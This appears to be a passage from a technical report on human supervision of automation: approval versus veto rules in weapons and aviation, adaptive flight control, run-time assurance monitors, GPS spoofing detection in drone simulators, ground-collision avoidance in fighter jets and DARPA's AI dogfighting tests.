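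In the busy session, the group that received recommendations had the lowest overall scores. The software highlighted periods when it predicted the participant would be overloaded, and suggested moving an attack to relieve the pressure. Participants under stress treated a predicted problem 10 or 15 minutes away as no less likely than one in the next five, and made more work for themselves by asking headquarters for delays. Cummings and Mitchell regarded this version as the closest to an approval rule, and so as evidence against the earlier result. But the software proposed schedule changes rather than shots, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people should approve each shot. It does show that a stream of proposals can distract people from more urgent work.

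Airline pilots have also missed errors in actions that needed their approval. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. In each, air traffic control sent instructions, the aircraft's automation proposed a response, and the pilot had to decide whether to accept the proposal. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object or intervene, but the pilots often missed it, especially under time pressure.

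In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself makes no sense, as with an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is reasonable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect. Pilots were worse at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

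A person can approve a change without noticing its side effects. In some aircraft, changing the runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent. This makes sense if the new runway means approaching from the opposite direction, but if it is parallel to the old one, the air traffic controller still expects the aircraft to obey those limits. A pilot who thinks only about the runway will approve the change and lose the limits too. Olson reports that nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page containing the information they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

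Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control were also worse at detecting conflicts. A proposal from a trusted controller seems to need less checking. The pilots worked only under approval, so these results don't show that a veto rule would have done better. But a designer still can't assume *a* is close to 1 just because a person must approve each proposal.

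Mixing the two rules can also slow and confuse operators. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes experiments in which participants assigned new photography tasks to drones and then changed the drones' routes. Participants were faster when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. With mixed levels, they sometimes acted on a false belief about what the automation was set to do. Choosing the rule that seems best for each function may therefore leave the operator waiting for an approval request that never comes. Ruff and Calhoun also found that high automation didn't always save time, since participants in one experiment took longer to choose routes because they were checking an imperfect aid.

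### Having a veto without being able to use it

A supervisor can notice a problem and still have no good way to intervene. Dekker and Woods explored this in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) with four air traffic controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher. They prepared the group to work under proposed rules that would let pilots choose their own routes and have controllers step in only when something went wrong. They then showed the group a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic, in which one aircraft had lost its radio and altitude reporting just after starting to climb.

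One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Others objected that suddenly directing so many aircraft would be "a mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would flood the controllers with messages. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft could make things worse, because nobody would know what the aircraft behind them would do. A general warning would help little while nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the incoming pilots could see the silent aircraft better on their own displays.

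Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. Controllers who intervene early have little evidence to justify disrupting so many flights, but if they wait for better evidence, they may have no time left to fix the problem. An automatic alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody still has to choose how early it sounds. The exercise was small, used still pictures and had no approval rule for comparison. It also had no time limit, so the decision would probably have been harder with moving aircraft. In another of Dekker and Woods's simulated incidents, controllers preferred telling aircraft in general where not to go over giving each aircraft its own instructions. Limited interventions like this give a supervisor an option between watching and taking over completely.

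The Patriot shootings of 2003 involved a similar problem, but the crews had far less time. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the aircraft had not answered the battery's electronic friend-or-foe query. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew had no direct data link showing the wider air picture and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18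 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

Patriot operators could stop a launch, but these crews had neither the time nor the information to know that they should. If the only change had been to require their approval, the same crews would have made the decision with the same information. More time would have helped the Tornado only if the crew had used it to wait or to check with somebody else, and their training encouraged neither.

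### When approval becomes a formality

The usual argument for requiring approval is that it keeps people engaged. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend approval over veto for military command systems for this reason, except when there is almost no time to decide. They also want the software to show the steps behind its proposal and make the operator question them. That would probably catch more errors than a bare "approve" button, but it would also slow each decision.

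High volume weakens the argument for approval. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors. An operator who receives 30 proposals an hour can check them all. At 60 an hour, the operator can check only half, and if they approve the rest unread, the share of errors caught falls to 45%. An operator with a veto who checks the same half and lets the rest go ahead catches just as many. At that point a equals v, and requiring approval delays the machine without improving safety.

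An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the war in Ukraine is pushing human review towards this point. Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras, and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide which to attack, and Ukrainian officials describe it as a filter for human judgement, not a replacement. The article raises the question of when tired analysts will start to "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can't properly check, and claims that this has already happened in other conflicts, including Gaza.

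Twelve thousand identified assets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night, which is too many for one person to check carefully. Ten analysts on duty at all times would have more than eight minutes for each. The article identifies a serious risk, but it doesn't show that Ukrainian approval has already become nominal, because it doesn't give the number of analysts, how long they spend on a target or how often they reject one. Many identified assets may also never become proposed strikes that somebody has to approve.

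The case against requiring approval is clearer for Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. US policy also permits this for some urgent defence. During a mass attack, waiting for approval could let through drones that kill people on the ground. A mistaken interception would usually do less harm if the target carried nobody, but falling debris can still hurt people. The interceptor must also be very good at telling drones from occupied aircraft.

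Supporters of approval can reply that it settles who is responsible, even when it doesn't prevent the mistake. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. He authorised his men to fire because radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He thinks software that pointed out contradictions in the reports might have helped, but he opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat.

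Ramos could have refused to authorise the shooting, or asked for more information first. Somebody who must approve a target every minute has much less real choice, and blaming that person can protect those who set the pace. Olson describes a related problem in aviation, where a pilot is responsible for an aircraft but lacks the authority to override its automation. Under a veto rule, the commander who switches the system on and sets its limits can still be responsible, provided that the organisation decides this beforehand and keeps a record. The article on Ukraine similarly argues that accountability can't depend on an operator's last click.

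The argument about escalation is stronger, because here delay can be useful. If two hostile forces both let machines return fire automatically, one false detection could start an exchange before any commander has decided to fight. Requiring approval gives people a chance to check the report or call the other side. In the cost comparison, d can then be negative, which makes approval the better choice even if people catch no more errors than they would with a veto. A quick, habitual click provides little of this benefit, so approval has to come from someone with the time and authority to wait. The Cipher Brief article would reserve approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and let supervised machines handle fast defensive ones. By that standard, an interceptor could destroy a drone over its own side's territory without approval, while a missile strike across a border would require it.

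## Building an adaptive controller that a person can supervise intermittently

A supervisor who checks a machine only intermittently relies on its controller to handle changes between checks. If ice forms on a wing or a drone picks up a heavier load, a controller with fixed settings may perform badly or lose control. An adaptive controller adjusts its settings as it runs. This allows longer gaps between checks, but the machine may then behave differently than it did when the supervisor last looked.

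### How the controller adapts

In model-reference adaptive control, which engineers at MIT worked on for aircraft in the 1950s, the controller compares the machine with a mathematical model of how it ought to behave, then adjusts itself to close the gap. The roll of an aircraft makes a simple example:

1. **The plant** is the thing under control. If x is the roll rate and u is the command to the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft), a simple plant is ẋ = −x + λu. The dot means "rate of change". The effectiveness λ (lambda) is 1 for healthy ailerons and 0.5 for ailerons that have lost half their effect. The controller doesn't know λ.
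2. **The reference model** describes the response the designer wants: ẋₘ = −2xₘ + 2r, where r is the roll rate the pilot asks for. After a change in r, the model covers about 63% of the difference in half a second.
3. **The tracking error** is the gap between the two, e = x − xₘ.
4. **The control law** turns the request into an aileron command, u = kᵣr + kₓx, using two adjustable gains.
5. **The adaptive law** changes the gains while there is an error: k̇ᵣ = −γre and k̇ₓ = −γxe, where γ (gamma) sets the speed of learning.

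If the pilot asks for a positive roll rate and the aircraft responds too weakly, e is negative, so kᵣ rises and the ailerons move further. With healthy ailerons, gains of kᵣ = 2 and kₓ = −1 make the aircraft match the model exactly. If the ailerons become half as effective, the matching gains are kᵣ = 4 and kₓ = −2.

To prove that this process doesn't run away, engineers look for a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling around a bowl with friction. Here it is

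V = e² + (λ/γ) × (sum of the squared gain errors)

where a gain error is the distance between a gain and its matching value. Working through the equations gives V̇ = −4e². V can never rise, so the tracking error and the gains stay within bounds, and if the pilot's requests are bounded too, the tracking error shrinks to zero.

The gain errors do not appear in V̇, so they need not converge to zero. The adaptive law can learn almost nothing while the aircraft flies straight. The controller can therefore follow the model well without identifying the fault.

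The proof also assumes that the plant's equations have the right form, with only some constants unknown, and that those constants stay fixed or change slowly. The ailerons must still push in the expected direction, the sensors must be accurate, and the actuators must have no limits. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2019) uses a version that allows for actuator limits, but its guarantee is weaker. If the aircraft would be unstable without its controller, the guarantee covers only a limited range of starting conditions and settings.

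### Which changes need a person

These assumptions suggest how to divide the work. In *Shared decision-making and control between humans and adaptive control algorithms*, Thomsen (2018) leaves unknown constants to the adaptive controller and brings in a supervisor when the form of the equations changes. In one of his simulations, a drone's actuator suddenly starts to respond in a more complicated way than the controller's equations allow. Both people and adaptive controllers struggle with such faults, so Thomsen gives the supervisor high-level decisions and leaves second-by-second control to the controller.

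| Change | What the controller can do | What it needs from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ailerons lose a quarter of their effect | Raise its gains | Nothing at once, but somebody should know |
| An actuator develops a delay that the equations omit | Possibly make things worse by adapting | A diagnosis, or a different controller |
| A sensor gives false readings | Follow the false readings accurately | A check against independent information |
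| The destination airport closes | Keep flying to it | A new goal |
| Too little control remains for the planned manoeuvre | Reduce the manoeuvre within preset limits | A choice between finishing the task and keeping a reserve |

A designer can automate some of the right-hand column, for example by programming a list of alternative airports, and the person then handles the cases nobody listed.

### Dividing the work between pilot and autopilot

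In *Resilient Flight Control* (2021), Farjadian, Annaswamy and colleagues propose dividing the work between a pilot and an adaptive autopilot. The pilot detects a fault, estimates its severity and adjusts the commands, and the autopilot follows those commands accurately. The design uses two ideas from research on how people keep complex systems working. "Capacity for maneuver" is the actuator authority left before the controller reaches its limits. "Graceful command degradation" is how far the aircraft may fall short of its original goal to preserve that authority. The architecture worked in simulations of a damaged F-16, given suitable inputs from the pilot.

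Eraslan and colleagues let the pilot make this trade with a single number, μ (mu). They reserve a buffer near the actuator's limit. When the adaptive controller requests a command u inside the buffer, which starts at b, the actuator receives

(u + μb) / (1 + μ)

With a limit of 10 and a buffer starting at 7.5, a request for 9.5 is unchanged at μ = 0, but falls to 8.5 at μ = 1 and 7.6 at μ = 19. The software also relaxes the reference model to account for the missing effort, so the controller doesn't treat the shortfall as an error and request more.

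Ten people tested this arrangement on a simulated F-16. Their only control was a lever that set μ between 1 and 20. The aircraft's actuators fell to 20% of their normal effectiveness and later to 15%. A sound and a coloured line signalled each failure and its severity, and graphs showed the control margin, the tracking and how far the goal had been relaxed. The control margin averaged 1.16 with the participants' settings, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots working alone, on a scale where 1 roughly marks the edge of the buffer.

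Giving the autopilot an estimate of the fault's severity helped further, cutting the deterioration in altitude tracking by about 29%. But software supplied the estimate, with a fixed error, so the experiment didn't test whether people can judge severity. The participants had also learned the best μ for each single failure beforehand, although combined failures needed different values. None of the autopilots in the comparison looked up μ in a table, so the results support changing μ after a failure but don't show that a person has to do it. The better argument for involving a person is that the right trade-off depends on the flight's purpose. For example, a loss of altitude accuracy matters more near a mountain than over the sea.

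Eraslan and colleagues tested the alternative, in which the pilot takes over from a simpler autopilot with fixed gains. Fifteen participants, one of them a pilot, used a joystick to keep a dot on a moving target. After a severe change in the aircraft's behaviour, a sound signalled them to take over. The sound came immediately, after 1.1 seconds (when a formula based on the control margin predicted that a pilot would notice the change), or after 5.5 seconds.

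| Alert | Tracking error | Rise in error around the failure |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 354 | 82 |
| After 1.1 seconds, from the control margin | 348 | 26 |
| After 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |
| No takeover | 478 | Not reported |

All three takeovers worked better than leaving the autopilot in control, but the difference between the first two tracking errors is well within statistical noise. The last column compares the ten seconds before the failure with the ten seconds after it. Eraslan and colleagues use it to measure how smooth the handover was, and conclude that an immediate takeover may be unnecessary. With the late alert, though, the failing autopilot was still flying for most of the ten seconds after the failure, so the score reflects the wait as well as the handover.

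With a milder failure and only three participants, the scores were almost equal. Participants with the late alert took control about 11 seconds after the failure, by which time the ten-second measurement had ended, so their score does not measure the handover. In both versions, a sound prompted the participants, who reacted in about a second. A pilot who had to notice a falling margin without a prompt would probably take longer.

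### When the person's delay makes the loop unstable

An adaptive loop that is stable by itself can become unstable when a person joins it. Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures*. The stability proof shows that the controller keeps the aircraft close to the reference model, but the reference model takes its commands from the pilot, who is reacting to the aircraft. If the pilot's late corrections drive the reference model into a growing oscillation, the controller makes the aircraft follow it, so the aircraft can go out of control even while the tracking error stays small.

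A simulation of a Boeing 747 at 40,000 feet used an equation in place of the pilot. Under the same controller settings, the aircraft was stable with a delay of 0.2 seconds but unstable with a delay of 0.5 seconds. Weaker corrections helped at the longer delay, where the aircraft was stable with a pilot gain of 4 but unstable with a gain of 5. The pilot and controller together would be stable at any delay only if the pilot gain were below 1, so that each unit of steady error produced less than one unit of command.

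Better adaptation doesn't prevent this instability, because in the analysis by Yucelen and colleagues, stability depends on the pilot and the reference model, not on the size of the unknown fault. Gentler control doesn't always prevent it either. As they raised the design's penalty on elevator movement, the simulated aircraft went from stable to unstable and back to stable. The same problem arises with a flexible four-rotor drone in *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (2020), where the operator's commands could make the reference model's state grow without bound unless the designer also checked the outer loop.

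Real pilots also adapt, so pilot and controller may each be adjusting to the other. *An adaptive human pilot model for adaptively controlled systems* argues for simulations with realistic pilot models before flight tests, and offers such a model. That model doesn't explicitly include the pilot's reaction delay, which *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) adds.

A supervisor who normally changes the target every ten minutes may end up closing a fast control loop by adjusting it every second in an emergency. To guard against this, the controller can limit how quickly it moves to a new target and display where the current command will take the aircraft, so that the supervisor doesn't correct an error the controller is already removing.

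### How adaptation hides trouble

In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot, which was not adaptive, kept the aircraft under control by turning the control wheel further and further until it had almost no authority left. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. US investigators concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control.

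Adaptation can make this masking more complete. When Yucelen and colleagues doubled the unknown disturbance in their 747 simulation, the control signal grew but tracking stayed similar, so a supervisor who saw only the tracking would have noticed little.

Take an actuator with a limit of 10 units that normally uses 4. If it loses half its effectiveness, it needs 8 units to produce the same effect, and the control margin falls from 6 to 2. Tracking looks unchanged. The situation is worse than a margin of 2 suggests, because each remaining unit now produces only half its former effect:

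| Effectiveness | Actuator use | Control margin | Extra effect available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 5.3 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If countering a gust took 1.5 extra units of effect, the healthy machine would show no visible difference, but the damaged machine would need 11 units in total and has only 10.

The display has to show actuator use beside its limit and the amount a healthy machine would need in the same conditions. A reading of "8 of 10, normally 4" reveals a problem even when the controller hasn't diagnosed it. An estimate of how much more effect the actuator could produce is also useful, but it depends on an estimate of the actuator's effectiveness, so the display should show how uncertain that estimate is.

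The control margin can mislead a supervisor if it is shown alone. In the takeover experiment, the failing autopilot kept the largest margin because it wasn't using the actuator effectively. The supervisor also needs to see how closely the aircraft tracks the original goal. Once the software has relaxed the reference model, the aircraft can follow that model perfectly and still miss what the person asked for.

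To decide when to call for help, the designer needs the extra effect required for the worst expected disturbance, g, the rate at which the available effect is falling, s, and the time needed for the person and machine to respond, T. The controller must call when

extra effect available ≤ g + sT

With g at 1.5, s at 0.05 units per second and T at 14 seconds, the threshold is 2.2. The machine reaches it at 62% effectiveness, when the actuator is using about 6.5 units and tracking still looks perfect. Waiting until the actuator uses 8 units would be too late. If the supervisor needs two minutes to return and respond, the threshold rises to 7.5, which is more than even the healthy machine has. No alarm setting can make the design safe in that case, so the machine has to protect itself before the supervisor responds.

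It must also do so after a sudden failure. If effectiveness drops from 100% to 50%, the extra effect available falls from 6 units to 1, below the 1.5 needed for a gust. The controller can restore the reserve by immediately reducing the manoeuvre from 4 units of effect to 3.5, then report the reduction to the supervisor. The supervisor can then decide whether to continue the task, but doesn't have to react quickly to save the machine.

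### Keeping the machine safe until the person responds

The simplest protection is to limit adaptation. A method called projection keeps the adaptive law from moving a gain outside a permitted range. Tohidi and Yildiz use it for one of the gains in their adaptive model of a pilot. In the roll example, the matching gain is 2/λ, so a ceiling of 5 on kᵣ would cover losses down to 40% effectiveness. If a gain reaches its ceiling, the fault may be outside the range the designer planned for, so this should trigger a call. Designers can also pause learning when the error is no larger than sensor noise, so that the gains don't drift during a quiet flight.

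These limits don't protect against a mistake in the equations. Run-time assurance adds a separate monitor and a simpler fallback controller that engineers can verify thoroughly. The adaptive controller normally runs the machine, but the monitor switches to the fallback before the machine reaches a state in which the fallback could no longer keep it safe. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft uses a similar principle.

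How early the monitor must switch to the fallback depends on what the fallback can do. A drone approaching a boundary at 20 metres per second, with a fallback that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres to stop. If detecting the problem and switching take half a second, the monitor must act at least 50 metres from the boundary. If the drone loses half its braking effect, it needs 80 metres to stop and the switching point moves out to 90. A monitor still set to 50 metres would switch too late. Engineers therefore have to verify the fallback for the damaged machine as well, or build enough margin into the switching point to cover the worst damage they allow for.

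A similar monitor can reverse the usual roles and track the person. The prototype in the University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* monitors the pilot and steps in when needed. It assesses how close the aircraft is to a loss of control using five two-dimensional envelopes, which cover factors such as aerodynamics, structural strength and control use.

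After switching, the machine can wait for its supervisor in a safe holding state, provided that the state suits the damage. Hovering isn't safe for a drone whose motors are already close to their limit, so it may have to land. The safe state also mustn't depend on anything whose failure caused the switch. For example, a drone that has lost its position signal can't use that signal to return home.

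Handing control back can itself cause a jolt. Suppose the autopilot is holding an actuator at 8 units while the pilot's stick is centred. If control passes directly to the stick, the command jumps from 8 to zero. A "bumpless" transfer adds an offset of 8 to the pilot's command, then slowly fades it out as the pilot moves the stick to compensate. Engineers can also avoid a jump when switching to a fallback controller by setting its internal state so that its first command equals the adaptive controller's last one.

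Even if the command stays smooth at handover, the pilot may not be able to control the aircraft afterwards. If handover removes the adapted gains and the aircraft has half its normal control effectiveness, the pilot must move the stick twice as far for the same response, and may discover this only after moving it too little. The controller can keep compensating in the pilot's control path, provided that the display shows this, but the out-of-the-loop problem remains.

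### The same cycle in software

Software that manages other software uses a similar loop, called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. IBM researchers popularised it in the early 2000s as a way for large computer systems to manage themselves. An online shop can use it to decide how many servers to run:

| Part | In the aircraft | In the online shop | What a person can contribute |
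|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Measure the roll rate | Measure response times | Observations the sensors miss |
| Analyse | Compare it with the reference model | Compare them with a target | A diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault |
| Plan | Choose new gains | Choose the number of servers | Approval, a veto or another plan |
| Execute | Move the ailerons | Start or stop servers | Work the software can't do, such as replacing a disk |
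| Knowledge | Reference model, gains and limits | Targets, past changes and budget | New goals and limits |

This loop can also hide faults. If a bug halves the work each server can do, the software may increase the number of servers from 4 to 8, out of a maximum of 10. Customers see no change, but the next rush will exhaust the remaining capacity. An engineer watching only response times would miss the fault, just as a pilot watching only the tracking error would.

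The control loop can undo what a person does. An engineer who shuts down three servers to investigate a bug may find that the software has started three more. To prevent this, the software has to store the engineer's action in the shared knowledge as a temporary limit, with an owner and an expiry time, so that the planning stage takes it into account. It should also record each change it makes and the measurement that prompted it, so that someone who has been away can see what it has been compensating for.

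*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (Firouznia, Peng and Hui, 2018) proposes also basing the decision on the supervisor's condition. Its controller assigns jobs to the automation or the person according to a model of how stress affects human decisions. This could keep work away from an overloaded supervisor, but if the stress estimate is wrong, the controller could also take away a decision that the supervisor was fit to make.

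### Detecting an attack that the controller cannot see

A false position signal can defeat most of these protections at once. In a GPS spoofing attack, somebody sends a drone false satellite-navigation data. The controller's data then show the drone following the planned route accurately while it actually flies somewhere else. The measured tracking error stays small, the control margin stays adequate, and a monitor that relies on the same GPS receiver detects no fault.

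*Platform for security-aware design of human-on-the-loop cyber-physical systems* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) presents RESCHU-SA, a simulator for studying how people supervise machines under such attacks. One operator supervises several simulated drones, using a map and video from their cameras. According to Duke University, each drone has two modes. In normal mode, the video matches the drone's position on the map. In attack mode, the map shows a false position, while the video shows where the drone really is. Researchers can choose when and where an attack happens, whether it is aggressive or stealthy, and what warnings the drone gives.

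The mismatch gives the operator independent evidence that something is wrong, such as when the map places a drone over a road junction but the camera shows a lake. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) proposed using people's ability to recognise places to help detect spoofing. In an experiment on the platform, operators correctly judged more than 80% of the possible attacks in 65% of the sessions. Incorrect judgements led 17% of participants to lose at least one drone.

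Those figures are promising for a check that needs no new sensor on the drone, but in about a third of sessions the operators did no better than 80%. The check also takes the operator's attention away from other drones, and it works poorly over open water or forest, where one place looks much like another. A designer can make the check easier by asking the operator to compare the camera and map when a drone passes a distinctive landmark. If the two disagree, the drone can switch to navigation that doesn't use GPS while the operator investigates, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

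## Giving the machine authority where the pilot is too slow in fighter aircraft

A fighter pilot can be in the loop for one function, on the loop for another and out of the loop for a third at the same time, mainly because some functions have to run much faster than others.

| Function | Time scale | What the machine does | The pilot's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft stable | Milliseconds | Corrects the control surfaces many times a second | Out of the loop for each correction |
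| Avoiding the ground | Seconds | Takes over just before a crash, then hands back control | On the loop while able to override, out of it while unconscious |
| Manoeuvring | Seconds to minutes | Normally carries out the pilot's commands; experimental software chooses its own manoeuvres | In the loop when flying, on it when software flies |
| Mission decisions, including firing weapons | Usually minutes | Collects and sorts information | In the loop |

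The flight computer handles stability because a pilot would react too late. Engineers made the F-16 slightly unstable at subsonic speeds so that it would turn more readily. If a gust lifts the nose, the nose tends to keep rising until the computer moves the tail to stop it. Suppose the deviation grows at p times its size per second, and the pilot corrects in proportion to the deviation after a delay of τ seconds. The pilot can keep the aircraft stable only if p × τ is less than 1. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a pilot would lose control of any aircraft whose uncorrected deviations double in less than about 0.2 seconds. A computer with a tenth of the delay could stabilize an aircraft whose deviations grow ten times as fast.

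### How automatic ground-collision avoidance works

Pilots can usually avoid the ground without help, but they sometimes fly a working aircraft into it, which is called controlled flight into terrain. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

Some pilots fail to react in time because a hard turn has drawn blood away from the brain and left them unconscious. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives an average of 12 seconds of incapacitation followed by 15 seconds of recovery. An aircraft diving steeply at 650 knots loses about 300 metres of height a second, so it would fall more than 8 kilometres in those 27 seconds.

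Others are awake but disoriented. Without a visible horizon or instruments, the nervous system can't fully distinguish acceleration from gravity, so a pilot can feel level while diving upside down. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* attributes an estimated 20–38% of fatal military flying accidents to disorientation. The F-16 also has a recovery system that the pilot can switch on, but it helps only pilots who recognise that they are disoriented, as The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) points out.

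The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) needs no action from the pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it, and the Air Force fielded it on the F-16 in 2014. It works as follows:

1. It combines the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with a digital map of the terrain.
2. It uses a model of the aircraft's performance to predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
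3. It compares that path with the terrain ahead.
4. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times normal gravity, as Air Force Reserve Command describes.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

The system waits until the last usable moment because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. The height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive at constant speed is

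h = (V² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity, γ (gamma) is the dive angle and n is the pull in g. The aircraft also loses V × sin γ for every second it takes to roll upright and begin pulling. For an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots), with a 5 g pull and 1.5 seconds to begin it, the heights are:

| Dive angle | Automatic recovery must begin by | Warning must sound by, if the pilot needs 3 seconds |
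|---|---|---|
| 10° | 90 m | 220 m |
| 30° | 400 m | 770 m |
| 60° | 1,080 m | 1,720 m |

A pilot who makes a shallow strafing run and pulls up at 150 metres would set off the warning every time but never trigger the automatic recovery. The recovery can start later than the warning because it doesn't need the three seconds a pilot takes to notice, understand and decide.

Waiting leaves little room for error, so the real system needs a margin for mistakes in the map or the aircraft's position. It also needs an accurate model of the aircraft. If a heavy load limited the pull to 4 g, recovery from the 60-degree dive would take another 230 metres.

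### Preventing false alarms without missing a crash

Auto GCAS has to prevent collisions, but according to Air Combat Command, it is also required to activate only when it must. An earlier trigger would save more aircraft in marginal cases but also interrupt more pilots who were in no danger. An unwanted pull-up could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire, and pilots who expect one may switch the system off.

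The US Navy tested for this when it developed a related system for older F/A-18 Hornets. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes three rounds of flights. Crews tested the system's response to different dives and recoveries in 32 flights, looked for false warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains in 16 more, and tested the full system in the final 16. The programme included hard turns and shallow strafing runs, which can look like the start of a crash. Crews found only minor anomalies, none requiring a design change. Those results are encouraging, but 16 flights can't establish how often a rare false activation would occur across a fleet.

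The Navy's system sounds a warning first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. It then levels the wings, pulls up and returns control. The older Hornets have manual throttles, so the system can't reduce engine power. This matters in a steep dive because the height needed to pull out grows with the square of the speed, so a 10% increase in speed adds 21% to that height. The Navy planned to begin fitting the system in 2026. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that newer Super Hornets and Growlers will get Auto GCAS.

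### A machine that supervises its pilot

Auto GCAS reverses the usual roles in supervisory control. The pilot runs the inner loop, while the machine monitors the flight and intervenes only if the pilot is about to crash. Boredom doesn't impair its monitoring, as it does for most human supervisors. The system also needs no time to work out what has happened, because it checks for only one condition.

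The pilot can still override Auto-GCAS, as Defence Blog notes. Requiring the pilot's approval instead would be useless here, because an unconscious pilot can't approve anything. The override mattered to the pilots who flew the early tests, who insisted on final authority over their aircraft, according to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*. However, a disoriented pilot may feel that a correct recovery is wrong and fight it. An override that requires a deliberate action, such as holding down a switch, is therefore safer than one that a startled pilot can trigger by pulling on the stick.

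Another approach is to monitor the pilot's body as well as the aircraft's path. *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* describes a system that would first prompt a pilot at risk of blacking out to strain harder against the g-forces, then help with the flying, and finally reduce the g-load. This could prevent the blackout, whereas Auto GCAS responds to the danger that follows. But predicting the state of a pilot's brain is less certain than measuring altitude, and the article warns that unnecessary interventions may reduce trust.

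In 2022 the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, most often when the pilot was disoriented. Lockheed Martin's page, *Auto GCAS*, lists 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s. If those are the same F-16s, the system had saved 16 pilots, because the F-22 has one seat. The total has probably risen since 2022. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time. That judgement is hard to dispute for two pilots who, Futurism reports, blacked out over Nevada before the system took over their aircraft at 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

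The next step is to avoid other aircraft too, and Weber describes a combined system that does both. Other aircraft are harder to avoid because they move and may turn the same way, so a manoeuvre that is safe for one aircraft must remain safe when the other responds.

### Letting software fly a dogfight

Auto GCAS flies one simple manoeuvre for a few seconds. In a dogfight, software has to choose manoeuvres continuously against an opponent who is trying to outguess it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Air Combat Evolution programme to test whether machine learning could do this. The programme used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can run experimental flight software.

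The programme's software first flew a real aircraft in December 2022, less than three years after it began flying simulated F-16s, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights and was dogfighting a crewed F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the test team started with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to riskier ones. In nose-to-nose passes, the aircraft came within 610 metres of each other.

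Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI agents, the trained programs that chose its manoeuvres. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. The X-62A can also disconnect experimental software automatically if preset limits are exceeded, a form of run-time assurance.

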